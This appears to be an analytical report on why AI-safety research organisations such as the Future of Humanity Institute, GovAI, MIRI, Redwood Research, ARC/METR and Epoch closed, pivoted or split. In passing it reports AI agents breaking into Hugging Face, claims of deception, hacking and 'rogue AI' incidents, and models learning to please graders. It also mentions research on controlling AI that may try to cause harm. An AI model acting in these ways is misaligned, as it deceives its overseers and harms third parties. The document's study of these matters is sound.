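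GovAI gave up an employer that could run its payroll and hold its grants, and took three years to replace it. In the meantime it relied on fiscal sponsors, first the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures. According to GovAI's governance statement from that period, the sponsor's trustees had authority over it, and its own advisory board could make recommendations but not binding decisions. Legally, GovAI had exchanged one host for another. The important practical difference was that the new host let it hire, though the trustees could presumably have stopped it.

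GovAI separated from its sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024. It set up an American charity with a British subsidiary and turned its advisers into a board of directors. It also more than doubled its operations team that year, partly to take over the sponsor's work. In 2025 it added recruiters, a separate human resources team and, by the time it published the report, a general counsel. An independent research organization may need as many administrators as a university institute does, but its director can decide to hire them.

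GovAI also lost its founder as a full-time leader when it became independent. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, took over as acting director. Dafoe went to DeepMind but remained GovAI's president and chaired its advisory board. A reader of the 2021 announcement objected that an organization partly led by a DeepMind employee would have a severe conflict of interest in any research on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and its later policy also ruled out donations from for-profit companies. The objection was fair, because Dafoe could withdraw from particular decisions and still influence which subjects the organization studied. He left the board in 2024 and is now listed only as an affiliate.

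GovAI's mission may have drifted since it left its university. At its relaunch, GovAI said its purpose was to build a research community dedicated to helping "humanity" through the transition to advanced AI. By 2025 its mission was to help "decision-makers" through it. In his introduction to the latest report, Garfinkel asks how those decision-makers can get valuable AI systems developed quickly and widely adopted, as well as how they can protect the public. GovAI now also advises AI companies on their safety policies. Someone who thinks AI development should slow down could reasonably dislike these changes.

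One changed word in GovAI's mission statement is still weak evidence of drift, since a centre for AI governance was always likely to address the people who govern. A better test is whether GovAI will criticize the companies it advises. In 2025 it published an analysis that raised concerns about policies allowing a company to relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model. That counts in GovAI's favour, though its researchers may have chosen not to write other criticism.

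Garfinkel still runs GovAI in 2026. Its *Team* page lists a new director of research, a new head of operations, and a four-member board that no longer includes Toby Ord, who had advised GovAI since it left Oxford. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (GovAI, 2026) reports on fellows who worked there from January to April. GovAI has also been setting up an office in Washington, and it planned to grow its research team by 25 to 50% during the year.

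GovAI's money comes mostly from the donors who paid for such work at Oxford. The EA Forum's reference entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy up to July 2022, and just over $770,000 from two other funders. Its supporters since then have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Leaving Oxford freed GovAI from a host that could stop it from spending its grants, but did not make those grants more secure.

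### The Global Priorities Institute

If the Future of Humanity Institute closed because it did not behave like part of a philosophy faculty, the Global Priorities Institute should have been much safer. It opened at Oxford in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. AI was only one of its subjects, and its work on AI was largely ordinary academic philosophy and economics. Elliott Thornley, for example, published a paper in *Philosophical Studies* on the problem of designing artificial agents that will let people shut them down.

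A university faculty could consider the Global Priorities Institute a success by academic standards. The institute's *History of GPI* lists papers by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which are among the most selective journals in the field. Some of these papers criticized ideas that were important to the institute's own supporters. David Thorstad argued in several of them that the case for spending heavily on existential risk contains mistakes, and in another that there is little reason to expect machines to improve themselves explosively. The institute also held 20 academic workshops and ran two series of memorial lectures, and young economists from its predoctoral programme went on to places such as Stanford and MIT.

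The institute did not depend on one leader either. Its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, handed over to Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt proposed adding more empirical economics, building a network of economists elsewhere, and exploring psychology and AI. She later resigned for what she called personal reasons, and Adam Bales became acting director. The institute continued for several years after Greaves's departure, with new hires and a new research agenda.

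Its finances are harder to judge. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for its operating costs sometime after an earlier grant in February 2023. Part of the money went through Oxford and part through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university. As Vivalt was leaving, she acknowledged that funding had become less freely available. She also said that the institute had other funders and was less dependent on Open Philanthropy than the funder's published grants made it appear. She denied that a shortage of money was the main reason the institute ran one of its fellowships less often, and pointed to the time the fellowship took from researchers.

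According to its published history, the institute closed at the end of July 2025, and other researchers will continue parts of its work. The history gives no reason for the closure and does not specify whether the faculty, the donors or the institute's own leaders made the decision. The tighter funding, the acting director and the fate of the institute next door are not evidence of why it closed.

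### A new institute during the freeze

The Faculty of Philosophy was not opposed to AI institutes as such, since it took on another donor-funded institute, the Institute for Ethics in AI, within about a year of freezing recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute. The new institute opened in 2021 with a donation from the financier Stephen A. Schwarzman, according to its *About the Institute*. Its researchers work on, among other things, how to govern and regulate AI, which is close to what GovAI was doing when it left the faculty that same year.

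The timing is further evidence that the university did not simply lack administrative capacity, although a large gift can pay for its own administrators, and the new institute may well have been planned before the freeze. The capacity available to any one institute also depends partly on whom the university chooses to serve first.

### Cambridge and Berkeley

There is less evidence on comparable centres outside Oxford, and most of it concerns how they began. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the administrator who dealt with the Oxford faculty for the Future of Humanity Institute, and for a time he worked for both institutes. Sandberg calls the two "sibling institutes" with a shared focus and different approaches. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, followed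 in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later career suggests one difference between the universities. He moved from administration into directing research projects and is now a research professor at Cambridge, where he runs a programme on AI within the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Oxford institute rarely managed to make senior appointments outside philosophy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's promotion shows that Cambridge could find a permanent place for someone who had helped to build such a centre, though one case cannot show that it is a better host in general.

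The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Open Philanthropy was its main founding donor. The center studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people want. A computer science department can recognize that as part of its field, and Russell didn't need approval from philosophers to hire engineers.

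| Institute | Host | Legal control of money | Leadership changes | Main funders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | The university, through the faculty | None; Bostrom led it throughout | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | Closed April 2024 |
| GovAI | Oxford until 2021, then fiscal sponsors until 2024 | Its own board since 2024 | Dafoe to Garfinkel, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview | Independent and growing |
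| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | The university, with some grant money passing through Effective Ventures | Greaves to Vivalt to Bales (acting) | Open Philanthropy and others | Closed July 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | The university | Founding executive director has moved on | Not established | No closure known |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | The university | Not established | Leverhulme Trust at its founding | Operating in 2026 |
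| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | The university | Founded by Russell; later changes not established | Open Philanthropy at its founding | No closure known |

### Fit, consent and leaving

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed despite its academic fit with Oxford. That fit may still have helped, since nobody has reported a freeze there like the one that led to the closure of the neighbouring Future of Humanity Institute. How much the case shows about fit depends on why GPI closed. If the faculty refused to keep hosting it despite its publication record, then good papers are not enough to keep a host's support. If donors stopped funding it, or its leaders thought the work was done, the closure is not evidence about the faculty's attitude. A brief explanation from Oxford or GPI would be more useful here than several more cases.

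Every institute that stays in a university needs its host's consent. Money from inside the university, or from a funder the university already knows, may help it keep that consent. According to Sandberg, 60% of the Future of Humanity Institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which belonged to the university and wanted its projects to succeed. After 2017 the largest sums came from an American foundation with no standing in Oxford. The institute became much richer but may have lost an ally. The Leverhulme centre's founding grant also fits this idea, but two examples chosen after the event are weak evidence for it.

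GovAI is the best evidence in favor of leaving, because it had shared a faculty, a donor and a hiring freeze with the colleagues who stayed. But it was not representative of the institute. It had a network outside Oxford and a director with other options, and soon after it left, governments and companies began to want advice on its subject. Some of the colleagues who stayed were studying the physical limits of what a future civilization could achieve, a subject in less demand. They might have found it much harder to raise the $3.8 million that GovAI raised in its first year.

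## Why did MIRI turn from technical research to policy and public advocacy?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave up most of its research by choice. In 2020 its leaders decided that their largest research effort had failed. In 2023 the public reaction to ChatGPT persuaded them that governments might be willing to stop the development of the most powerful AI. Nobody outside MIRI could easily have forced the change, because it wasn't part of a university and had enough money for several years' work. The change fits the definition of a pivot, although it was much like a closure for the researchers whose team MIRI ended in 2024.

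Most of this history comes from MIRI's own posts. Outsiders can check its account of its spending but not of its unpublished research.

### From building AI to studying its dangers

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, the goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon concluded that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to the problem of building such an AI with goals compatible with human values, now called the alignment problem.

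From 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI led to the community website LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it renamed itself MIRI and turned to mathematical research, in a programme it called Agent Foundations.

One problem in that programme, known as tiling agents, concerned AI systems that can rewrite their own programs or design successors. If the new version is more intelligent, the old one cannot predict in detail what it will do, and can rely on it only for general reasons, such as knowledge of its goals. The researchers looked for conditions under which a safety property would survive each rewrite. They hoped people could use the same conditions to judge when to trust an AI system more intelligent than themselves.

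### The research that MIRI kept private

In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) invited software engineers to join the new work and said the institute would no longer disclose its research by default, because it feared that publishing might help others build dangerous AI sooner.

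Even the aims of this research were hard for an outsider to grasp. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* says the institute was seeking new low-level foundations for optimization, looking for parts of cognition that could be made very transparent, and experimenting with some specific alignment problems. MIRI seems to have hoped that engineers could build a capable AI from parts they understood, instead of training one and then working out what it had learned. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his share of the private work only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things.

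The team and MIRI's spending both peaked in 2020. At the end of 2019, the institute had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as writing that the directions had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected.

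Soares was writing only about the research directions MIRI began in 2017. Agent Foundations continued for another three and a half years, and the published research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was mathematical theory.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the private programme was a bad idea, the team carried it out badly, or its leaders gave up too early. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who answered comments on MIRI's fundraising post (2025), thinks it was the right bet at the time but produced essentially nothing. Abram Demski, who worked on tiling agents at MIRI, thinks secrecy slowed the research by removing the feedback that public work receives, though he notes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that some people at MIRI disagree. The staff believed that a sufficiently good result would lead to something, but it was never clear to him what. This criticism is persuasive, because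 even a breakthrough would have had to reach the companies building AI before it could make anyone safer.

For the next two years MIRI had no main plan. It supported some research on a small scale, looked for better ideas, and published essays and dialogues explaining why it thought the situation was so bad. Roko, a forum user who looked up MIRI's records, found that it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022.

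### The argument of 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI models. Harlan Stewart, who later joined MIRI's communications team, reports that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. MIRI's leaders had not expected the public or policymakers to be so receptive.

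Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, published its new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would continue some research but would probably give higher priority to policy and communications.

1. Research on alignment will probably not succeed before someone builds smarter-than-human AI.
2. Governments might agree to halt the development of such AI.
3. They are more likely to agree if policymakers and the public understand the danger.
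4. MIRI is well placed to help them understand it.

Bourgon thought the plan was very unlikely to work, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. To refute him, a critic would have to show not only that a halt is improbable but also that MIRI could have spent its money and people on something with a better chance.

### Will alignment research come too late?

MIRI based the first premise on slow progress, both its own and everyone else's. It thought most of the field was either working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. It also thought time was short. In an internal poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated how long human-level AI would take to arrive. The median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6.

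One serious objection is that MIRI judged a whole field by the failure of its own approach, which it had developed before modern AI existed. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for *Asterisk*, points out that the AI systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were coded by hand. Today's systems are neural networks trained on vast amounts of human writing, yet his conclusions are the same. Collier suggests that this training may pass on human values and ways of thinking, which could make alignment easier than MIRI expects. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also criticizes the book, and its title implies that no evidence could count against the book's story. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the matter, since they wrote the piece for the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and began by noting that critics say their work will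 destroy the world.

Sabien replies that the argument never depended on how engineers build the machine. He thinks that among systems powerful enough to end wars or cure ageing, those that don't care about people are far easier to make than those that do. Training makes the problem worse, he argues, because engineers understand a trained system less well than one they designed. He adds that current systems already show the deception and hacking that MIRI had warned about for years. Another commenter objects that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than the book's claim that everyone will die.

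That distinction matters for judging the book, but the strategy depends only on the weaker claim that research will be late. Sabien's reply gives that claim some support, and MIRI's own record gives it less. Nobody outside MIRI could inspect its failed programme, so the failure is weak evidence about what other groups might achieve with other methods. A median of nine years was also about as long as MIRI had spent on mathematical research, so its pessimism must have rested mainly on how little it thought that research had produced.

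### Would governments agree to stop?

The most obvious objection to the second premise is that no major government wants a halt, and each has a reason to continue if it suspects the others of cheating. MIRI's staff have worked on the problem of cheating. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose legal bans on dangerous research and several ways to verify compliance. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has also addressed the objections that countries outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or that someone might secretly spread a training run over many sites.

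This work makes a halt look more enforceable, but it doesn't make any government want one. MIRI has compiled statements, dating back to 2017, in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures express willingness to engage on global AI governance. A government can make such statements sincerely and still be far from agreeing to a halt.

For governments that would not agree, MIRI's strategy had a more modest aim. It wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. This aim is more plausible because a government can prepare for an emergency without first accepting that one is coming.

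Another critic, a reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, said that the extra time from a halt would be valuable only if someone used it, and asked why MIRI would not at least host research that the world would need during a pause. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in Agent Foundations to support it themselves, but he thought it was good on balance that the work existed.

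Yudkowsky and Soares also want to use the time differently. They think people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at their present level of intelligence. One reader of the strategy replied that serious enhancement seems many decades away. If so, a halt would have to last decades, which makes the second premise harder to defend.

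### Does public understanding help?

Some people sympathetic to MIRI worry that talk of extinction makes it sound like a crank and loses it opportunities that a gentler message would keep. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* answers that MIRI considered the alternatives and chose bluntness because it is asking for measures so drastic that only the whole message could motivate them. MIRI accepts that some people may dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term, and expects to keep a reputation for honesty. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book addresses the same worry in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, and quotes praise from several people who have held American national security posts. These endorsements show that the message does not put off everyone respectable, but they don't show how many officials it did put off.

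A more difficult objection is that governments will halt AI only after an alarming accident, and that they would then do so whether or not anyone had advocated for it. Bourgon had partly anticipated this, as he thought MIRI could lay the groundwork for policies that governments might adopt when alarmed by a disaster short of an existential one.

Later events are compatible with both views. MIRI reports that members of Congress have said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but nobody outside MIRI has confirmed this. In 2026 MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls by company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents involving rogue AI. MIRI did not cause these events, but it may have prepared some people to take them seriously. Bourgon's argument requires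 only that, though it would be very hard to measure.

### Was MIRI the right organization for it?

MIRI published the strategy with a note from a dissenter, who argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards, and arguments aimed at government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. They thought influencing those decision-makers and building agreement among researchers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI followed some of this advice when it set up a team to work on the technical side of governance.

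One critic of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser complained that Yudkowsky and his colleagues react to disagreement with anger and contempt, and asked how such people could succeed at advocacy. Another reader of the same exchange thought Sabien had explained MIRI's case very well. On LessWrong, a reader was puzzled that MIRI, which had paid communications staff, argued so little with informed critics who were writing in their spare time. A second reader answered that MIRI should talk to policymakers first, because policymakers have different questions.

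MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, a tax status that restricts how much it can lobby, so it had to leave some of the political work to allied organizations. It also admitted that it was new to policy and communications. But it had been explaining this danger for twenty years, and its success in 2023 was a reason to think it could reach a large audience. MIRI may still not have been better at persuading people than at mathematics, but its leaders thought its mathematics was no longer achieving much.

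### New leaders, new teams and the researchers who left

MIRI announced its change of leadership in October 2023, three months before announcing its strategy. Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive, and Soares moved from chief executive to president. Two senior recruits ran the main activities, with Gretta Duleba managing communications and Lisa Thiergart managing research. The technical governance team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI wanted it to have five to eight members by the end of 2024.

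MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team as part of the reorganization, announcing in June 2024 that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to become independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had since lost confidence that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered and rejected two alternatives: giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with restricted funding and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, as they had already done with the AI Impacts project.

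In Demski's account, MIRI "eliminated" the team. He spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs. When he wrote, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding. He asked readers to support him through Patreon and planned to continue the same research more publicly.

The others did not immediately form a new organization. A supporter who was advising them reported that they had no agreed leader or agenda, and that he or she was looking for an umbrella body to host them as individuals. The supporter had at first thought MIRI's decision was very bad and had drafted an open letter against it, but concluded after talking to the team that its members would be better off with their own budget than inside an organization that expected little from them. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that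 its American sister project had hired two mathematical researchers as MIRI moved away from that kind of research. One of them, Alex Appel, had co-written some of the theory that MIRI singled out in 2020.

### What the change cost

MIRI could afford to spend years choosing a new direction because donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021. Its annual spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from a low of $5.4 million in 2022 to a high of $7.7 million in 2020, according to two of its posts. Hannan and Freeman's theory of structural inertia predicts that a long reorganization is dangerous, and a charity with six months of reserves would probably not have survived this one.

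MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors signed in July 2026, show how far the work itself changed.

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Research fell from half of MIRI's spending to less than a quarter. Alignment research probably fell more steeply, since MIRI counts most of its governance work as research.

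At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It did not know whether donors who had funded alignment research would also fund advocacy, and it had received only about $600,000 in contributions and grants that year. Donors had also placed about $6.1 million of its assets under a time restriction that ended in 2025.

A year later, MIRI's reserves were much less comfortable. Its runway had shortened because its reserves were falling while it planned to spend more. MIRI (2025) expected to finish 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, and planned to spend about $8 million in 2026. MIRI (2025) told its newsletter readers that it had enough money for 15 months.

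MIRI therefore held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money. The total was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser, but well short of the target.

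MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI says these gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. If its reserves started at about $10 million, it can now pay for more than three years at the 2026 budget. Moskovitz gave about 60% of the new money, much more than the public appeal raised.

### The book and the work since

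Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares received millions of views. Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. MIRI thinks it had a large effect on public discussion, but that it is too early to know whether this will lead to action.

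By December 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including both authors. The governance team had drafted its international agreement and advised on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bourgon had testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. MIRI planned to hire more people for both teams in 2026 and to put more effort into helping others use its existing work than into producing new material. It continued to support a small amount of alignment research.

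MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily AI news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will become interested in extinction, its main one. The plan is reasonable, but it could lead MIRI to drift if the popular subjects gradually took over, and a few months of output are too little to judge whether that is happening.

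### A pivot, or something else?

The first of the three questions for telling a pivot from drift is whether the mission changed or only the agenda. MIRI can make a good case that only its agenda changed. Its goal both before and after 2024 was for humanity to come safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It also says that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, so the halt it demands is a means to an end.

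MIRI's official documents only partly match its new work. The tax filing that Roko quoted listed raising awareness as one of MIRI's charitable purposes, which fits, but it also included a plan for MIRI itself to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals, "as necessary". The audited accounts for 2025 still describe MIRI as pursuing its objective through the mathematical study of intelligent behaviour, although it spent twice as much on outreach as on all research that year. These are probably old sentences that nobody revised. A donor who relied on them would be badly misinformed, though MIRI's website and appeals are clear about the new strategy.

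MIRI also announced the change and gave reasons, though somewhat late. In 2020 it had admitted that its 2017 research directions had failed, when only its own staff could have known. The shift to policy happened during 2023, but Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to a United States Senate forum that November still described MIRI as an organization that studies technical challenges. The full explanation followed about five weeks later. The delay was short, and Yudkowsky had already called for a ban in *TIME* in March 2023.

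Few people had an obvious financial reason to want the change. MIRI was replacing work that donors had supported with work they might not support. Yudkowsky and Soares became much better known, but MIRI says producing and promoting their book cost far more than it earned. The $10 million gift came two years after the new strategy, so it is poor evidence of a financial motive.

The best case for another name rests on changes to the organization more than to its mission. If an organization is a set of social relations, as Stinchcombe held, one could say that a research institute in Berkeley closed between 2020 and 2024, and that an advocacy group with the same founder, name and bank account replaced it. Sabien himself calls MIRI "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the ship whose planks were all replaced one by one. One reader suggested that MIRI change its name again, since an institute for machine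 intelligence research was now calling for a ban on much of that research.

This description fits the Agent Foundations team but is too strong for MIRI as a whole. The same people made the decisions throughout, based on their changing estimates of what might work. That continuity depended heavily on two men, since the research programmes began when Yudkowsky and Soares believed in them and ended when they stopped. It also depended on a very broad mission. An organization that exists to make the arrival of advanced AI go well can call almost any new activity a pivot, and under that mission MIRI has tried to build such AI, study it and stop it.

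## Why did other research nonprofits change agenda, split or become companies?

Redwood Research, like MIRI, gave up its first main project because the results disappointed its leaders. Money mattered more at Ought, a nonprofit that turned its research assistant into a company, and at Conjecture, which was a company from the start and turned to products after it failed to raise enough for research. The Alignment Research Center spun off its evaluation team as a separate nonprofit, and Epoch AI lost three researchers to a start-up that many people in AI safety disliked.

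The organizations themselves wrote most of the detailed accounts of these changes, and some of their harshest critics are anonymous.

### Redwood Research's first projects

Redwood's first big project used adversarial training, which makes an AI system more reliable by finding inputs on which it fails and training it on them. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) is an interview with the former OpenAI engineer who led the work. His team used one AI model to continue stories, often fan fiction, and a second model, called a classifier, to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. People then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those. Injuries in stories harm nobody, but as with real catastrophes, nobody can write down a complete rule for recognizing them.

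Redwood Research's project fell short of its aim, which its retrospective describes as a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. Redwood thought this would have been the first demonstration that a modern AI system could avoid a hard-to-define disaster with extremely high reliability. It also expected that the team would have to invent new techniques, and that some of these would help with much more powerful systems.

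One critic called the failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences. On a standard image test, the best systems still got fewer than half of the images right after the images were altered in ways a person would barely notice. Another reader thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but took too long to see that its particular approaches were unlikely to work. This reader agreed that most specialists would have called the problem infeasible, but did not think that was a reason to avoid it.

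Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the staff had reviewed the literature and consulted experts beforehand. He admitted important mistakes but denied that they came from ignorance of the field. His admission partly supports the reader who blamed the execution, but a better team might also have failed, given the long record of failure elsewhere. Outsiders can at least debate this, which they can't do with the research that MIRI kept private.

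Redwood also worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what a trained model is computing internally. Thomas thought its most significant output was a method called causal scrubbing. To test an explanation of a model's behaviour, a researcher replaces the internal values that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then checks whether the behaviour survives. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series by two anonymous writers, rated this work as more novel and rigorous than Conjecture's best-known posts, but doubted that Redwood's research so far had been worth its cost.

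Redwood later left interpretability too, and now mainly studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The evidence that poor results forced this second change is weaker. Thomas's praise for causal scrubbing shows that Redwood's leaders were proud of some of the work, but they could still have doubted that more of it would help.

There is no sign that a shortage of money forced either change. Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main funder and one of its chief executives sat on Redwood's board, so outsiders would have had trouble seeing any pressure from it. But the first project failed, which is enough reason to end it, and Redwood itself published the failure.

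### The Alignment Research Center and METR

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) split even though neither half had failed. Paul Christiano, who has since left, founded it to align future AI systems with human interests. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* describes its main work as theoretical. One problem it studies is eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding a method that makes an AI system honestly report what it knows, including things people cannot check. A second team, ARC Evals, tested what existing AI models could do.

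According to METR's list of its own posts, ARC's evaluation team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave. On 4 December it took the name METR and said it was finishing its "incubation period" at ARC to become a standalone nonprofit. The phrase suggests that ARC had only ever meant to house the team temporarily, but it was used when the split was already happening, so it is weak evidence of what anyone originally planned.

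The two teams' needs had probably grown too different for one organization. In June, the evaluation team sent comments to a US government agency about holding AI developers accountable. A week after announcing the split, it published a case for responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In December, it offered bounties for tasks that would test how well AI agents work on their own. This work requires engineers, government contacts and access to companies' newest models, while theorists mostly need time and a few colleagues who can follow the mathematics. An organization that does both has to explain itself to two sets of donors and recruits, and a dispute between its evaluators and an AI company could cause trouble for its theorists too.

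The split also meant that each group needed its own administration, and the evaluators lost daily contact with people thinking about future systems, who might have told them which of today's tests will stop working. Neither drawback seems very serious. METR's announcements describe a planned departure, whereas GovAI had left Oxford to escape a host that controlled its hiring. Both of ARC's agendas continued with the people who had been working on them.

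Splitting from ARC did not make METR independent of the companies whose models it tests, so it still runs the risk of co-optation that Selznick described. METR was still doing such work in August 2026, when it and Redwood both reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The researchers who left Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures and forecasts progress in AI. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, describes it as an AI governance institution that Tamay Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. In April 2025, Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil left to start Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy".

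TechCrunch reported in *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) that people on X were mocking both the company's goal and what it implied about Epoch, a respected institute. One of Epoch's directors posted sarcastically that "a comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday. One writer feared a repeat of Anthropic, with people tied to effective altruism again starting a company that made AI more capable.

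The researchers could use the skills they already had. A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what a model can do, and a developer can use similar tasks to train the model to do them. Someone who has spent three years finding out where AI fails knows what AI companies would most like to buy. The same is true of anyone who evaluates AI for safety, so an organization doing this work can expect some of its staff to receive offers from AI companies.

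The departures do not settle whether Epoch itself drifted. Three people left openly for another company, but Epoch did not become Mechanize, and it was still publishing data on AI progress in September 2026. However, during the argument another of Epoch's founders wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development, so that people could benefit sooner. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, and worried more about concentrated power and people gradually losing control. One commenter had concluded that safety organizations should hire people who share their values. Another replied that Mechanize did not obviously conflict with Epoch's values.

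If the second commenter was right, some of Epoch's supporters had misunderstood its mission. Grimes and colleagues define drift as a break that outsiders perceive, so this would count as drift under their definition. "Misunderstanding" seems a better word for it, and Epoch could have prevented it by stating its views earlier. The founder's statement came only after the criticism had begun, so it is weak evidence of what Epoch's founders believed in 2022. A donor who had given money to reduce the risk of an AI takeover would have good reason to ask what they believed then.

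### From Ought to Elicit

Ought began by studying how people could supervise an AI system's reasoning. Developers usually train a system as a whole by rewarding final answers that look good, so it may learn to produce answers that look good to the grader whether or not they are right. Ought wanted developers to supervise the process instead, by breaking a hard question into steps that people could understand and check. For example, to find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, a program might ask a small model whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, and then combine many such answers.

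In Ought's early experiments on this idea, which it called factored cognition, the staff could have used essays, exam questions or film reviews as tasks, and had no good reason to prefer any of them. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or they had picked a bad task. Ought therefore built Elicit, an AI research assistant for scientists, and chose what to study based on its users' questions. It had also built a forecasting tool called Ergo, but dropped it after concluding that a lack of good research and reasoning held forecasters back more than their software did.

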